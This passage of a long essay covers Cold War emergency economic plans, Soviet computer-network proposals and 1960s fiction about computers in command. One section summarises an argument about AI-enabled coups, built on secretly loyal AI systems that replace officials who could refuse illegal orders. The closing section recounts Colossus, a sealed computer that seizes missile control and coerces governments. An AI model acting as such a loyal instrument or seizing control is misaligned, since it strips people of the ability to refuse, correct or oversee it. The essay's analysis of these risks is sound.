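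The remaining titles suited a peacetime arms programme. After a nuclear attack, a president would probably want the other four restored within hours, when many members of Congress might be missing or dead.

### Nine letters from Eisenhower

On 6 March 1958 Eisenhower wrote to six private citizens, two cabinet secretaries and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Each was to head a standby agency, a government body planned in peacetime and activated only in an emergency. *President Eisenhower Designated Private Citizens to Take Control of the Government* (2004), an announcement by CONELRAD, a website about Cold War popular culture, made the details public.

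Frank Pace of the arms maker General Dynamics was to run transport, and Harold Boeschenstein of Owens-Corning Fiberglas was to run production. Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson was to run food. Frank Stanton of the broadcaster CBS was to run communications, and his colleague Theodore Koop was to run censorship. When CONELRAD published its findings, Koop's letter was the only one still classified, but an unclassified document revealed his role.

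Fox News' *Eisenhower had plan for continuity of government* reports that the president chose administrators as much for where they lived and how well he knew them as for their expertise. Aksel Nielsen, his regular fishing companion, was chosen to run the nation's housing. Location was a sensible criterion, since an administrator who lived in Washington might well die in an attack, but friendship is harder to defend as a qualification for the job.

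The government made no public announcement. Stanton, who had no government experience, accepted the role, though he told a reporter decades later that he was "surprised and startled by the breadth of the assignment", according to History News Network.

An administrator appointed by letter did not yet have a working agency. Under the following year's plans, the existing departments would manage the economy first. The president could then sign orders on the day of the attack creating agencies for transport, communications and economic stabilisation. Agencies for food, production, energy, housing, manpower and health would be created only when conditions required them, so Boeschenstein might have had no agency to run for the first weeks.

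### Orders in a sealed envelope

Seven weeks after the letters, Eisenhower's *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan of 1958* (1958) proposed putting civil defence and mobilisation under one office. The resulting Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization produced *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* (1959), a plan for a crippling surprise attack. It assumed 60 million casualties, 48 million of them killed or fatally injured. It also assumed that Washington would be unusable and that about 120 million Americans would be unhurt.

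These assumptions went beyond what the government had recently thought it could handle. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Eisenhower saying in March 1958 that there must be some level of damage beyond which no organisation could function. His mobilisation chief, Gordon Gray, said he had assumed up to 50 million casualties, half of them dead, and thought anything worse would be unmanageable. A year later the planners assumed nearly twice as many deaths and still wrote detailed policies for food, fuel and factories.

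Under Plan D-Minus, the government would at once impose ceilings on prices, wages, salaries and rents. It would ration consumer goods, restrict people's movements, requisition property, and control production, transport, labour, fuel and food. The planners sorted the president's draft orders into those to consider immediately, those to consider the same day, and those to hold in reserve for later.

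The reserve included a bill called the War Resources Act, which the planners wanted Congress to pass after an attack. It would have restored all four of the powers that an earlier Congress had let lapse, and it also covered plant seizures, employment control and censorship.

The planners meant to rely on "the extraordinary powers of the President under the Constitution" if no law allowed an action and waiting for one would endanger the country. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim when Truman seized the steel mills. A court might well be more willing to accept the claim after 48 million deaths, but the planners could not be sure it would.

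The procedure for issuing an order was roughly this:

1. The president signs a prepared document.
2. Each agency concerned receives a message with the document's code word.
3. The agency head opens a sealed envelope and looks up the code word to find the document's number.
4. The head takes the copy with that number from separate storage.
5. Field offices, once notified, act immediately without waiting for further direction.

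No computer takes part in any of these steps. The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization defined damage assessment as appraising the effects of an attack and exploring alternative programmes for using what survived. The centres that ran models such as PARM could therefore calculate, and perhaps advise, but people would have given the orders. The calculations might also have come late, since the planners expected to need months just to find production bottlenecks.

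### Freezing the price of flour

Officials kept the planned price freeze for decades. By 1985 it was part of Federal Emergency Plan D, a classified collection of draft presidential documents. Clinton St. Quarterly's *Our Government's Official Plans to Tidy Up the Day After* (1985) reports that the freeze exempted only products for military use. The collection also included a proclamation of a state of war, with blanks for the date and the enemy's name, for use if no Congress survived to declare war.

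A price freeze is easy to order but hard to maintain when costs rise. Suppose a sack of flour sold for $5 in a town before the attack. The mill still charges $3, but damaged roads and scarce fuel have raised the cost of delivery to $4. A haulier who obeys the freeze loses $2 on every sack, so the flour stays at the mill. Officials then have to order the delivery, subsidise it or raise the price ceiling.

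Without a freeze, the price might rise far beyond $7, and people whose bank had failed could not pay even $7. The planners' concern was reasonable, because they expected the prices of some essentials to rise sharply while other prices collapsed. But a freeze also needs rationing and transport orders, and both require officials who know where the flour is.

Planners also had to decide who would bear the losses. At the 1980 exercise REX-80 ALPHA, held inside a hollowed-out mountain in Virginia, economists imagined that two trillion dollars' worth of property had been destroyed. Gary Robbins of the Treasury favoured protecting banks and helping entrepreneurs start again. He would compensate people for a house, since workers need somewhere to live, but not for seventeen Rembrandts. Such choices define the objective, as the weights in a linear programme do, and a few officials made them without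 public debate.

### From the president to the plant manager

Plan D-Minus divided authority among several levels of government.

| Who | What they would do |
|---|---|
| President | Sign, change or withhold the draft orders |
| Director of Civil and Defense Mobilization | Coordinate the whole effort and delegate powers over allocation, requisition and plant seizure |
| Departments, and later the standby agencies | Manage their own sectors, such as food or transport |
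| Regional directors | Coordinate federal offices in their regions, and direct them where appropriate |
| Federal field officials | Follow instructions stored in advance until central control returned |
| State and local governments | Carry on normal civil functions |

The planners expected that whoever succeeded the government in Washington could control only part of the economy from a bunker. They thought local officials in damaged areas could manage only the simplest rationing, and they expected controls to have little effect in fallout areas until people lost their fear of radiation. Workers could in effect refuse an order by staying in their shelters.

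A state government had less freedom to refuse. If it was "unable or unwilling" to perform essential functions, the director could take them over. The word "unwilling" covers a governor who thinks the orders are unlawful as well as one who has lost his staff and won't act.

Plant managers had no formal place in this hierarchy, but Dresch and Ellis (1968), in *Institutional Factors in Total Vulnerability*, a study for the Army's Office of Civil Defense, expected an attack to increase their role greatly. They expected local businesses to take on some of the government's work and federal officials to make decisions normally left to industry. Their prediction about managers seems right, because the manager of a surviving mill would know which machines worked and which workers had turned up, while a regional director might have only pre-war records.

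The National Plan for Emergency Preparedness, issued in 1964, set out the duties of each level of government in a range of emergencies. Officials did not keep it current, and Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979), in *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, recommended withdrawing it as a first step towards a better plan. They had reviewed the research and held conferences with more than forty scientists and officials. They found no single physical obstacle that would rule out recovery, but also no proof that the country could recover. The main open questions were about management, and they thought the lack of realistic management plans could be an "Achilles heel".

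The civil defence agency and its predecessor spent more than $17 million on contract studies of recovery between 1963 and 1973, but money for research was not the whole problem. In *Our Missing Shield*, Yoshpe (1981) traces civil defence through six organisational homes between 1950 and 1979, and also blames excessive secrecy, limited federal power, and neglect by presidents and Congress.

### The case for drafting ahead

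There are three political objections to these plans. The first is secrecy, since citizens could not debate orders they had never seen. Plan D-Minus forbade agencies to copy the draft documents. An agency could use their wording in its own training instructions only if it presented the words as its own and did not mention the plan.

The private administrators were also unelected, and the Senate had not voted on them. They would have taken charge of whole industries, some closely related to their own businesses. A broadcasting executive overseeing communications would bring useful knowledge, but he might also be inclined to protect the existing networks.

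The limits on duration were weak too. The list of draft orders has military personnel serving until six months after the war or emergency, but gives no end date for the price ceilings or the standby agencies. Congress would ratify much of this by resolution only after the president had acted. One draft proclamation authorised the arrest of people "considered dangerous to national security", and a president could have misused it to arrest some of the politicians entitled to object.

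The planners replied that improvising would be worse. A FEMA official told Clinton St. Quarterly that after an attack the president would have no large staff to prepare legal documents, "so these have been done ahead of time". Dresch and Ellis thought it hazardous to start planning after the attack, when resources might be so scarce that only an almost perfect plan would keep industry going. But they admitted that nobody could test a detailed plan properly, so they preferred to leave most details until later.

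This is a good argument for writing the orders in advance, but it doesn't justify the secrecy or the missing end dates. A tired president in an aircraft is more likely to issue a bad order than a committee with a year to think is to write one. But a draft can include an expiry date as easily as a price ceiling. Congress could have publicly passed a standby law that took effect only after an attack and lapsed after ninety days unless Congress voted to renew it.

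Some secrecy was reasonable. An enemy could use the location of a relocation site, and shopkeepers who expected a price freeze might raise prices first. Neither reason required hiding the general powers a president would claim.

### What stands in 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the three surviving titles of the Defense Production Act remain in force but are due to expire on 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the clause that moves their expiry to that date from 30 September. The president signed the stopgap bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill extended the Act.

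Expiry dates restrain the Act only loosely. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, in 1990–91 and in October and November 2025.

*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, notes that a few sections of the Act never expire. One of them, section 104, stops the president from using the Act to control wages or prices unless Congress agrees first, so Plan D's freeze would need some other legal basis. Section 707, also permanent, protects people from damages for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This is fair to a firm that has no time to ask a court whether an order is valid, but it also makes obeying the order safer than refusing it.

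The law also still provides for a volunteer reserve of industry executives whom the government can call up in an emergency, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The reserve resembles Eisenhower's arrangement but has a public legal basis. Classified drafts of emergency orders still exist, but the public does not know what the current ones contain.

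Presidents often use the Act in peacetime. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it over munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Much of the Act's recent use involves funding more than orders, and the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion under it for the 2027 financial year. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

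Congress has considered tighter limits. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. As of August, the Congressional Research Service had found no matching Senate bill. A June amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit the president's control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. The planners of 1959 could have included a similar time limit and still had their orders ready to sign.

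### When officials cannot refuse

All these arrangements depended on people. A president could sign the price freeze, but agency heads, regional directors, inspectors and hauliers had to carry it out, and any of them might have refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check.

Their argument is that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems become able to do those people's jobs, a leader no longer needs their consent. The leader could openly make the systems loyal to one person, or someone could secretly build in a loyalty. A small group with sole access to the best systems could also use them to plan a seizure of power. A coup might then need only a few helpers instead of thousands.

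Part of the danger comes from losing independent judgements. Suppose an illegal order must pass through five officials, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The order gets through about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If five copies of one AI system replace the officials, the copies will probably all make the same decision, so the order gets through about four times in five, even though each copy is as likely to refuse as the official it replaced.

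Real officials don't decide independently. Frightened people copy each other, and field staff under Plan D-Minus had instructions to act at once. Many officials may follow the printed order for each one who deserts, as Martine does in *Limbo*.

Truman's seizure of the steel mills is a harder test for the argument, because officials did not stop it. The Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, carried out the order. Truman returned the mills after the companies sued and won. This case suggests that owners' legal challenges and court rulings are a more important check on government control than civil servants who refuse orders.

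But a court has no staff to take back a steel mill. Its ruling worked because Truman accepted it, and because he would have needed officials willing to defy the judges if he hadn't. If AI systems loyal to him had run the mills, he could have ignored the ruling with much less help. So the argument holds, though it may matter most that officials can refuse after a court has ruled, when they decide whether to obey the court or the president.

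The best reply is that AI could refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. A system has no career to protect and no family to threaten, and its makers can test it on thousands of such orders before anyone uses it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want developers to build systems that obey the law and will not help with coups. If such systems worked, an AI official might be a better safeguard than a frightened field officer with a sealed envelope.

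An automated system could be relied on to refuse illegal orders only if no single leader could retrain it or replace it with a more obedient one. The system would also need a way to identify illegal orders, which is difficult when a president claims emergency powers that no court has examined. A human official reading a secret order for the first time would face the same difficulty. Publishing the general terms of emergency orders in peacetime would help both officials and automated systems, because judges could rule on the terms early and developers could test whether their systems follow the rulings.

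## Soviet proposals for one computer network for the army and the economy

In 1959, Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet army engineer, tried to persuade his government to build a single computer network that would help run the economy in peacetime and work for the army in war. American planners were then filing draft orders in sealed envelopes, but Kitov's plan needed no standby laws because the Soviet state already owned and directed the factories and railways.

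Kitov was deputy head for science at the Defence Ministry's Computing Centre No. 1, which he had founded in 1954. Space engineers came there at night to calculate orbits, and his staff built the M-100, an air defence computer that could do 100,000 operations a second.

Kitov's interest in cybernetics might have ended his career a few years earlier. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) describes a press campaign that attacked the subject as an American pseudoscience. One journalist cited a *Time* cover showing a computer in uniform as proof that American science served the military. Libraries withdrew Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, but Kitov found a copy in the secret library of a design bureau. In 1955 he and two mathematicians published the first Soviet article in favour of cybernetics, and by 1961 the Communist Party had promised in its programme to use it in industry, transport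 and planning.

### The letter to Khrushchev

On 7 January 1959 Kitov wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. *Анатолий Иванович Китов* (Shilov and Kitov, 2021), a collection that the colonel's son helped to edit, prints the letter in full. Kitov complained that the government's staff cuts were largely fictitious, because offices abolished posts that were already empty or the dismissed officials found similar jobs elsewhere. In any case, he wrote, the country lost far more through bad planning and supply than it could save on salaries.

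He wanted to replace "manual and personal forms of management" with computers. The largest enterprises and ministries would get machines first, then communication lines would link the machines into groups, and eventually the groups would form one national system. He expected resistance, so he also asked for a new body with the power to inspect any ministry and make it automate. He warned that the project would fail if institutions could decide for themselves whether they needed computers.

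Leonid Brezhnev, then a Central Committee secretary, called Kitov in to discuss the letter. Kitov later recalled Brezhnev explaining that the party consulted leading workers and collective farmers when problems arose. Kitov asked whether Brezhnev would also consult them if he fell ill, or see a doctor.

The government adopted only the less threatening part of Kitov's proposal. A commission under Admiral Aksel Berg, a radio engineer, approved his ideas, and in December 1959 the Council of Ministers ordered new computers for planning and statistics. The order omitted the national network and the body that would have forced ministries to join.

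### The Red Book

That autumn Kitov had sent Khrushchev a second proposal, a top-secret report of about 200 pages that became known as the Red Book. In it, Kitov criticised the Defence Ministry for being slow to adopt computers and proposed joining the country's computing centres, most of them military, into one network.

*InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) connects such plans to air defence. The United States was building SAGE, a computer network for directing the response to an air attack, and the Soviet Union had decided to build similar networks for air defence, missile defence and tracking objects in space. Kitov thought the army would need the full capacity of his proposed network only during fighting. In peacetime the machines could work on economic and scientific problems, so the state would not have to pay for two sets. Special military units would operate them, because he considered military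 staff more disciplined. *От кибернетики и АСУ до цифровой экономики* (Kitov, Muzychkin and Nedelkin, 2020) compares these units to the army's signal troops.

The saving came with a serious weakness. If the army needed a fifth of the machine time in peacetime and all of it in war, the civilian economy would lose its four fifths when war began, just when officials most needed it to allocate fuel and food. After years of relying on the network, they might no longer be able to do this by hand. Some accounts say only the main resources would switch to military work. That would be better, but someone would still have to decide how much computing the bakeries and railways could keep.

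Kitov proposed concealed communication lines between the centres and the civilian stations that collected data. An enemy would have trouble finding and cutting these lines, but could still bomb the centres. He preferred a few large centres to many small machines scattered among enterprises. In his 1961 article *Кибернетика и управление народным хозяйством*, Kitov pointed out that a centre with several identical machines could keep working while engineers repaired one of them. This protects against breakdowns, but a bomb would destroy all the machines in the building. However, he planned to open the centres as independent offices and link them later, so a centre that lost contact with the rest could presumably have kept serving its district.

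The network would have produced calculations and recommendations. In the same article, he wrote that a single data-processing system did not require complete centralisation, since separate planning bodies could use the shared figures to make their own decisions.

### Why the Defence Ministry refused

The Central Committee sent the Red Book to the Defence Ministry, which the book criticised. The ministry appointed a commission of about thirty generals and officers under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky. Vladimir Isaev, who worked for Kitov and attended as a member of the centre's party committee, describes the hearings in computer-museum.ru's *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*. He says Rokossovsky never came and nobody was allowed to read the Red Book. Members of the commission quoted fragments of it and attacked them.

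They accused Kitov of disgracing the ministry's leaders, seeking promotion, and leaving the party's leading role out of his plans. Isaev and one other officer disagreed in writing, and Isaev refused to withdraw his statement when senior officers pressed him. Isaev was a loyal friend of Kitov's, so his account is hardly neutral, but Kitov recalled similar hostility.

Officially, the commission rejected the plan because mixing military and civilian work would be inefficient. This objection had some merit, since civilian users would have needed access to secret machines and the army might have been blamed for shortages of shoes. But the commission's members could not read the report, so they probably did not judge it carefully on technical grounds. Kitov thought that powerful people feared computers would leave them without jobs.

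In the summer of 1960 the party expelled Kitov and the ministry removed him from his post. He later had to leave the army too. Berg and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov continued to support him, and that September the three published an article in the party's main journal, *Kommunist*. They promised that computers would cut the time needed to plan supplies from three or four months to three days and would halve the administrative staff.

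### Glushkov's pyramid

Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took the idea further by proposing a single automatic system for processing economic information and managing the economy. Later versions of the proposal became OGAS, the National Automated System. In October 1962 he warned in *Pravda* that unless its methods changed radically, planning would occupy the entire adult population by 1980. According to New East Digital Archive, 3 million officials were already trying to track the economy's information in 1960. In November 1962 Glushkov met the deputy premier, Alexei Kosygin, who supported him.

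Accounts of OGAS usually describe a pyramid with one centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local terminals. Glushkov changed the numbers over the years. According to Gerovitch, the design his commission completed in 1964 had one main centre in Moscow, 50 centres in large cities and 6,000 local ones. It would have cost about 5 billion roubles, needed 300,000 trained staff and begun operating in 1975.

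At the time, four separate services for planning, supply, statistics and finance collected much the same figures from each factory. In Glushkov's system, the factory would enter each figure once. Central data banks would store it, and officials anywhere in the country could look it up after the computer had checked their authority. Glushkov also wanted to replace banknotes with electronic payments, partly to discourage theft and bribery. The president of the Academy of Sciences advised him to leave this out of the main plan, and the party never approved it.

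The 1964 design barred economic information from circulating outside the network. The designers wanted to stop officials from bypassing the network, but the rule would also have left a factory director or minister who distrusted a plan with no independent figures to dispute it. People could still formally reject the computer's advice, but they would have found it hard to justify doing so.

*Times Higher Education*'s review of *How Not to Network a Nation* calls the Soviet design rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the self-healing networks then under development in the West, in which messages can take another route when a centre fails. If Glushkov's main centre in Moscow had failed, the regions would have lost the only place where anyone could balance the national plan and their only official channel for the figures. Khrushchev argued for discipline in a speech in March 1963 by saying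 that under communism a single faulty screw would stop the whole installation.

### How Washington saw it

American officials followed these plans with alarm. The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and its secret reports listed a planned "unified information net" among the strategic threats. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned in a memorandum that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the USSR a tremendous advantage. He thought self-teaching computers might be running whole groups of Soviet industries by 1970, and that the United States was finished if it continued to ignore cybernetics.

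An American reviewer of a Soviet book on the subject suggested that cybernetics might be one of the weapons Khrushchev had in mind when he threatened to bury the West. The fear was about what a planned economy could do if its planners had enough computing power. The Eisenhower administration had cancelled Project SCOOP nine years earlier, so a Soviet success would have shown that the idea behind it could work.

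The Americans were reading statements of what the Soviets intended to build. No part of the national network existed when Schlesinger wrote, and the man who first designed it had lost his job two years earlier for proposing it. Soviet cyberneticians had good reason to make large promises to their leaders, and American analysts who wanted attention for the subject had reason to repeat those promises.

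### What the ministries built instead

Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. His successors abolished the regional economic councils around which Glushkov had designed the network and brought back ministries for separate industries, so the plan he submitted in July 1965 no longer matched the structure of the government. A decree of 1966 gave the Central Statistical Administration the national network and told each ministry to build its own systems. The Administration wanted to organise the network by region and Gosplan, the state planning agency, by industry, and neither built it while they argued. Between 1966 and 1970, enterprises and ministries created more than 400 separate management systems that were not connected to each other.

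Glushkov tried again after news arrived of ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. On 1 October 1970 the Politburo accepted OGAS in a reduced form. The reduced plan kept the computing centres and the factory systems, but dropped the national management system meant to connect them. It also replaced the powerful new state committee that Glushkov wanted with a modest department. Losing the committee, which was roughly the body Kitov had asked for in 1959, probably mattered more than any cut to the equipment, because no other body could make ministers share data.

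From 1971 to 1975 the number of computer systems in the ministries grew almost sevenfold, and many used incompatible machines and programs. This suited the ministries very well, because a minister could now watch subordinate factories more closely without showing the figures to a rival. But if the ministry that made tanks had spare copper and the ministry that made radios had run out, the radio factories would still stand idle, even if each ministry had an excellent computer record of its own stocks.

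Kitov designed one of these systems. He had wanted one network for the army and the economy, but ended up computerising military production one ministry at a time. After working on software for air defence, he became chief designer for the Ministry of Radio Industry. *The Unified State Network of Computing Centers*, on computer-museum.ru, reports that the government made his system the standard for all nine defence-industry ministries.

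Isaev recalls in Shilov and Kitov's collection that Gosplan's main computing centre calculated the country's military-economic plan. It did so without a live network of data from the factories. Its staff took precautions that Isaev knew from Computing Centre No. 1, where a duty officer had once noticed a car outside with an oddly shaped aerial. The staff there feared that someone was picking up signals from the machine, so they moved their most secret work to the night shift and called in military patrols to watch the approaches.

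Planning for the national network continued. A 1975 version called for 200 shared centres in large cities, 2,500 for groups of enterprises and 22,500 in individual enterprises, at a cost of 40 billion roubles. Between 1976 and 1985 the state opened 21 shared centres, which served about 2,000 enterprises. In October 1985 Kitov wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev about the scattered and uncoordinated systems. According to *Anatoly Kitov* (Kitov, Shilov and Silantiev, 2015), Kitov was told by telephone that the party had more important tasks.

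### Why nobody built the network

Gerovitch mainly blames the ministries. Information gave them power, and a shared network would have exposed their mistakes and threatened their jobs. According to rumour, even Kosygin turned against OGAS because he feared that the Central Committee would use it to control his government. Benjamin Peters reaches a similar conclusion in *How Not to Network a Nation*, writing that the story has "far less to do with the technology itself" than with institutions (quoted in a review by Yee, 2017).

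Western analysts instead blamed poor telephone lines, unreliable modems and a weak software industry. At the shared centres, connections did often break and programs did freeze, so users carried in decks of punched cards and carried out printed results. Gerovitch objects that Soviet engineers overcame much harder problems when they built nuclear weapons and spacecraft. The comparison is not quite fair, because a bomb programme can send its best people and equipment to a few sites, while this network needed ordinary lines and ordinary staff to work in thousands of places. But the technical weakness was itself partly a result of the rivalry, because no institution owned the network or would invest in improving it.

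Rivalry also explains the timing better, because the Politburo removed the national management system in 1970, before anyone had tried and failed to make it work. A partial success could not win over the doubters, because the promised benefits depended on nearly everyone joining.

A group of Soviet economists who favoured market reforms also objected that the network would preserve an outdated system of central planning and use up money needed for reform. Factories and central offices already manipulated their figures, so computers would produce distorted plans faster. Glushkov hoped to prevent this by collecting data at the source, before middle-ranking officials could alter it. But the source was usually a factory whose director wanted an easy target and plenty of steel, and reporting directly to Moscow would not remove his reason to falsify the figures.

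### Hayek, Lange and the price of coal

The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a deeper objection to central planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that even if everyone were honest, a central office could not gather the knowledge it needed, because much of that knowledge concerns particular places and moments. A manager knows that one boiler is about to fail, or that a nearby farm will sell firewood this week. Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

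The Polish economist Oskar Lange had argued in the 1930s that a socialist planning board could imitate a market by trial and error, raising a price in a shortage and lowering it in a surplus. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He regarded the market as an old, slow computing device.

A small example shows where they disagree. Suppose that at a price of *p* roubles a tonne, users want 100 − 2*p* tonnes of coal and mines supply 3*p* tonnes. Lange's planning board might first try 10 roubles. Users want 80 tonnes and the mines supply 30, so the board raises the price and tries again. A computer goes straight to the answer:

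100 − 2*p* = 3*p*, so *p* = 20

At 20 roubles, users want 60 tonnes and the mines supply 60. If a cold week raises demand to 120 − 2*p*, supply and demand balance at 24 roubles and 72 tonnes, but a computer that still has last week's figures will keep the price at 20. Users will then want 80 tonnes, 20 more than the mines supply. A coal merchant who saw a queue at the gate would raise the price without knowing these equations.

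Lange was right about the arithmetic, at least for a problem of this size. He also admitted that a whole economy might be too complicated for the computers of his day, and that markets would still be useful. His argument about long-term investment was better. A planner can learn little from today's prices about what a country will need in fifteen years, and a computer can compare several possible futures. A faster computer does not answer Hayek's question of where the 100 and the 120 come from.

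A network solves part of this problem, because factories can report the cold week on the day it begins. Kitov's 1961 article gives the sensible rule that central control cannot work if conditions change irreversibly before a report can reach the centre and an order can come back. If the report takes two days, the decision one and the order two, the centre should leave alone anything that can go wrong in under five days. Local control also fails if the people on the spot lack the information they need. Better communication lines shorten the delay, so the centre can manage more. They do not help with information that nobody thought to include on the form, which is why the settlers in "Autofac" had difficulty refusing the milk.

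Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge is a reason to think that OGAS would have disappointed its designers if it had been finished. It does not explain why the network was never built, since ministers blocked it for other reasons.

Lange's case for direct allocation is strongest in war, when prices are less useful because the state is buying most of the output or because survivors of a nuclear attack have no money. But bombing also makes the centre's figures wrong within minutes, and the person who knows whether a bridge will still carry a coal train is probably someone at the bridge.

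## Three stories of the 1960s about who is really in command

The Soviet economists who opposed OGAS warned that false figures from factories would only produce bad plans faster. Isaac Asimov based his short story "The Machine That Won the War" (1961, reprinted in *Robot Dreams*) on the same problem. In the story, the public believes that a computer directed the war, but people secretly directed it. Later in the decade, D. F. Jones and Harlan Ellison wrote about computers that do take command.

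### The men who corrected Multivac

Earth has just destroyed the Denebians, an enemy from another star, after at least ten years of war. Everyone gives the credit to Multivac, a computer so large that thousands of people have lived in the tunnels inside it. A hundred smaller computers on Earth, the Moon, Mars and Titan prepare its data on production capacity, resources and trained manpower. Multivac only advises. Lamar Swift, the head of the Solar Federation, receives its reports and decides what to do.

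During the celebrations Swift sits in the empty corridors with two colleagues. John Henderson, the chief programmer, confesses that the data became worthless in the second half of the war because civilian and military leaders hid their failures and exaggerated their successes. Henderson began by changing obviously impossible figures. When nothing terrible happened he grew bolder, and by the end he was writing whatever data he thought Multivac needed. American planners later encountered real failures of wartime data in Nifty Nugget, a 1978 exercise in which mobilisation broke down.

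Max Jablonsky, who interpreted the output, then admits that he never trusted it. His good technicians had left to look after computers in space, and the new components were unreliable, so he adjusted the results by intuition. Swift isn't shocked, because he had his own doubts and tossed a coin whenever he faced a particularly hard decision.

Nobody in the story gave up command. Swift could refuse any recommendation, but he didn't know that the recommendations were guesses by two subordinates.

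### Whether hidden correction is a safeguard

Henderson was right to change impossible figures. The War Production Board's committee similarly cut the agencies' claims for steel, but the agencies knew about the cuts. Henderson and Jablonsky each made corrections in secret, and two corrections that are sensible separately can together produce a mistake.

Suppose the factories can make 100 tanks a month and report 120. Henderson knows that they exaggerate by a fifth, so he divides by 1.2 and enters 100. Jablonsky knows it too, so he divides by 1.2 again and tells Swift to expect 83. Swift may then call off an attack he has enough tanks for. If the attack goes ahead and fails, nobody can tell whether the factories, Henderson, the machine or Jablonsky was at fault. The factory managers never hear that anyone disbelieved them, so they have no reason to stop exaggerating.

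The secrecy also made a working inspection system useless. Henderson prepared some of his figures on a part of the computer called the Annex. Jablonsky received three reports of this unauthorised use but ignored them because he thought nothing about Multivac mattered any more.

Henderson's reason for keeping quiet is believable. The war effort and public morale depended on faith in Multivac, so he expected Swift to disbelieve and replace him. His replacement would have faced the same figures and had the same reasons to say nothing.

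Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021) reads the story as driven by guilt and the urge to confess. The men feel free to confess because Earth has won, and Henderson tells himself that everything was therefore for the best. One victory is poor evidence of that, since the Denebians had no computer like Multivac and Earth might have won sooner with unfalsified figures.

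The hidden corrections may do the most harm in peacetime. Multivac will be back at work within about a week, and officials who wrongly believe that it won the war will probably trust it with more. In Asimov's loosely related 1958 story *All the Troubles of the World*, Multivac runs Earth's economy. Asimov doesn't present one story as the sequel to the other, but a public that had heard only the official version of the war could plausibly agree to such an arrangement.

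Freedman (2024), in *Dystopian Visions*, defends what Jablonsky calls the "bugger factor". When Freedman builds a spreadsheet that makes decisions, he lets the user adjust the result, because some cases need common sense. That seems right, and it doesn't require secrecy. Henderson could have recorded the original figure, his own figure and his reason in a file that only Jablonsky and Swift could read. Jablonsky would then have left the tanks at 100, and the public still wouldn't have known.

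### What the coin is good for

Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s ‘The Machine That Won the War’* (2023) argues that trusting the coin and trusting Multivac are both ways of escaping responsibility. Swift more or less agrees, since he recommends the coin because it relieves an executive of the burden of deciding. But he hid the coin, so it could relieve him only in private. If he had lost the war, he could have publicly blamed Multivac, much as the survivors in *Limbo* blame EMSIAC.

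Tossing a coin has some military merit, because an enemy cannot predict it. In the earlier example of a war program choosing where to attack, an attack in the north scored −5 if the enemy had massed there and 3 if not, and an attack in the south scored −1 if the enemy had massed there and 2 if not. A commander who always attacks in the south can lose 1 every time once the enemy notices. A fair coin does worse if the enemy masses in the north, because the average score is then −1.5. But a commander who attacks in the north 3 times in 11, at random, averages about 0.09 wherever the enemy masses.

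Chance can therefore beat a fixed plan, but only if someone has calculated the odds from the sort of figures Swift didn't trust. His fair coin is harmless when two plans are about equally good, but when a decision is hard because the information is bad, it gives him an even chance of picking the worse plan.

### Colossus and the missiles

Jones, a British writer who had been a naval commander in the Second World War, published the novel *Colossus* in 1966. In it, Professor Charles Forbin builds a computer to coordinate the defences of the West, and the President chooses to give it full control of the missiles. The President then announces that he has ensured peace, according to the summary by the publisher, Hachette.

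The President also gives up any way of taking the missiles back. Kirkus Reviews' January 1967 notice of *Colossus* quotes the novel's boast that once the machine has started "no human being can touch Colossus". It is sealed because an enemy might kill or frighten a president who had to give the order to fire, or might gamble that he would hesitate, and none of this works on a machine that nobody can reach. But its makers can't reach it to correct a mistake either. The President loses command when he switches it on, and only finds out later.

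The Soviet Union then reveals that it has a similar computer, Guardian. Colossus, which is working more than 100 times faster than Forbin's team had expected, asks to communicate with it. People can still refuse at this point, because the machines need a line between them. The two governments provide one, but they are alarmed by what the computers send each other and cut it. The computers use their missiles to force the governments to restore the line, and the leaders of both countries take orders from them afterward.

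Colossus was given only missiles, but its demands soon go beyond defence. It wants a much larger computer, and the people living on the site it has chosen must leave. The site is the Isle of Wight in Jones's novel and Crete in the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. To meet the demand, somebody has to move a whole population and find the steel, concrete, ships and labour for an enormous building project.

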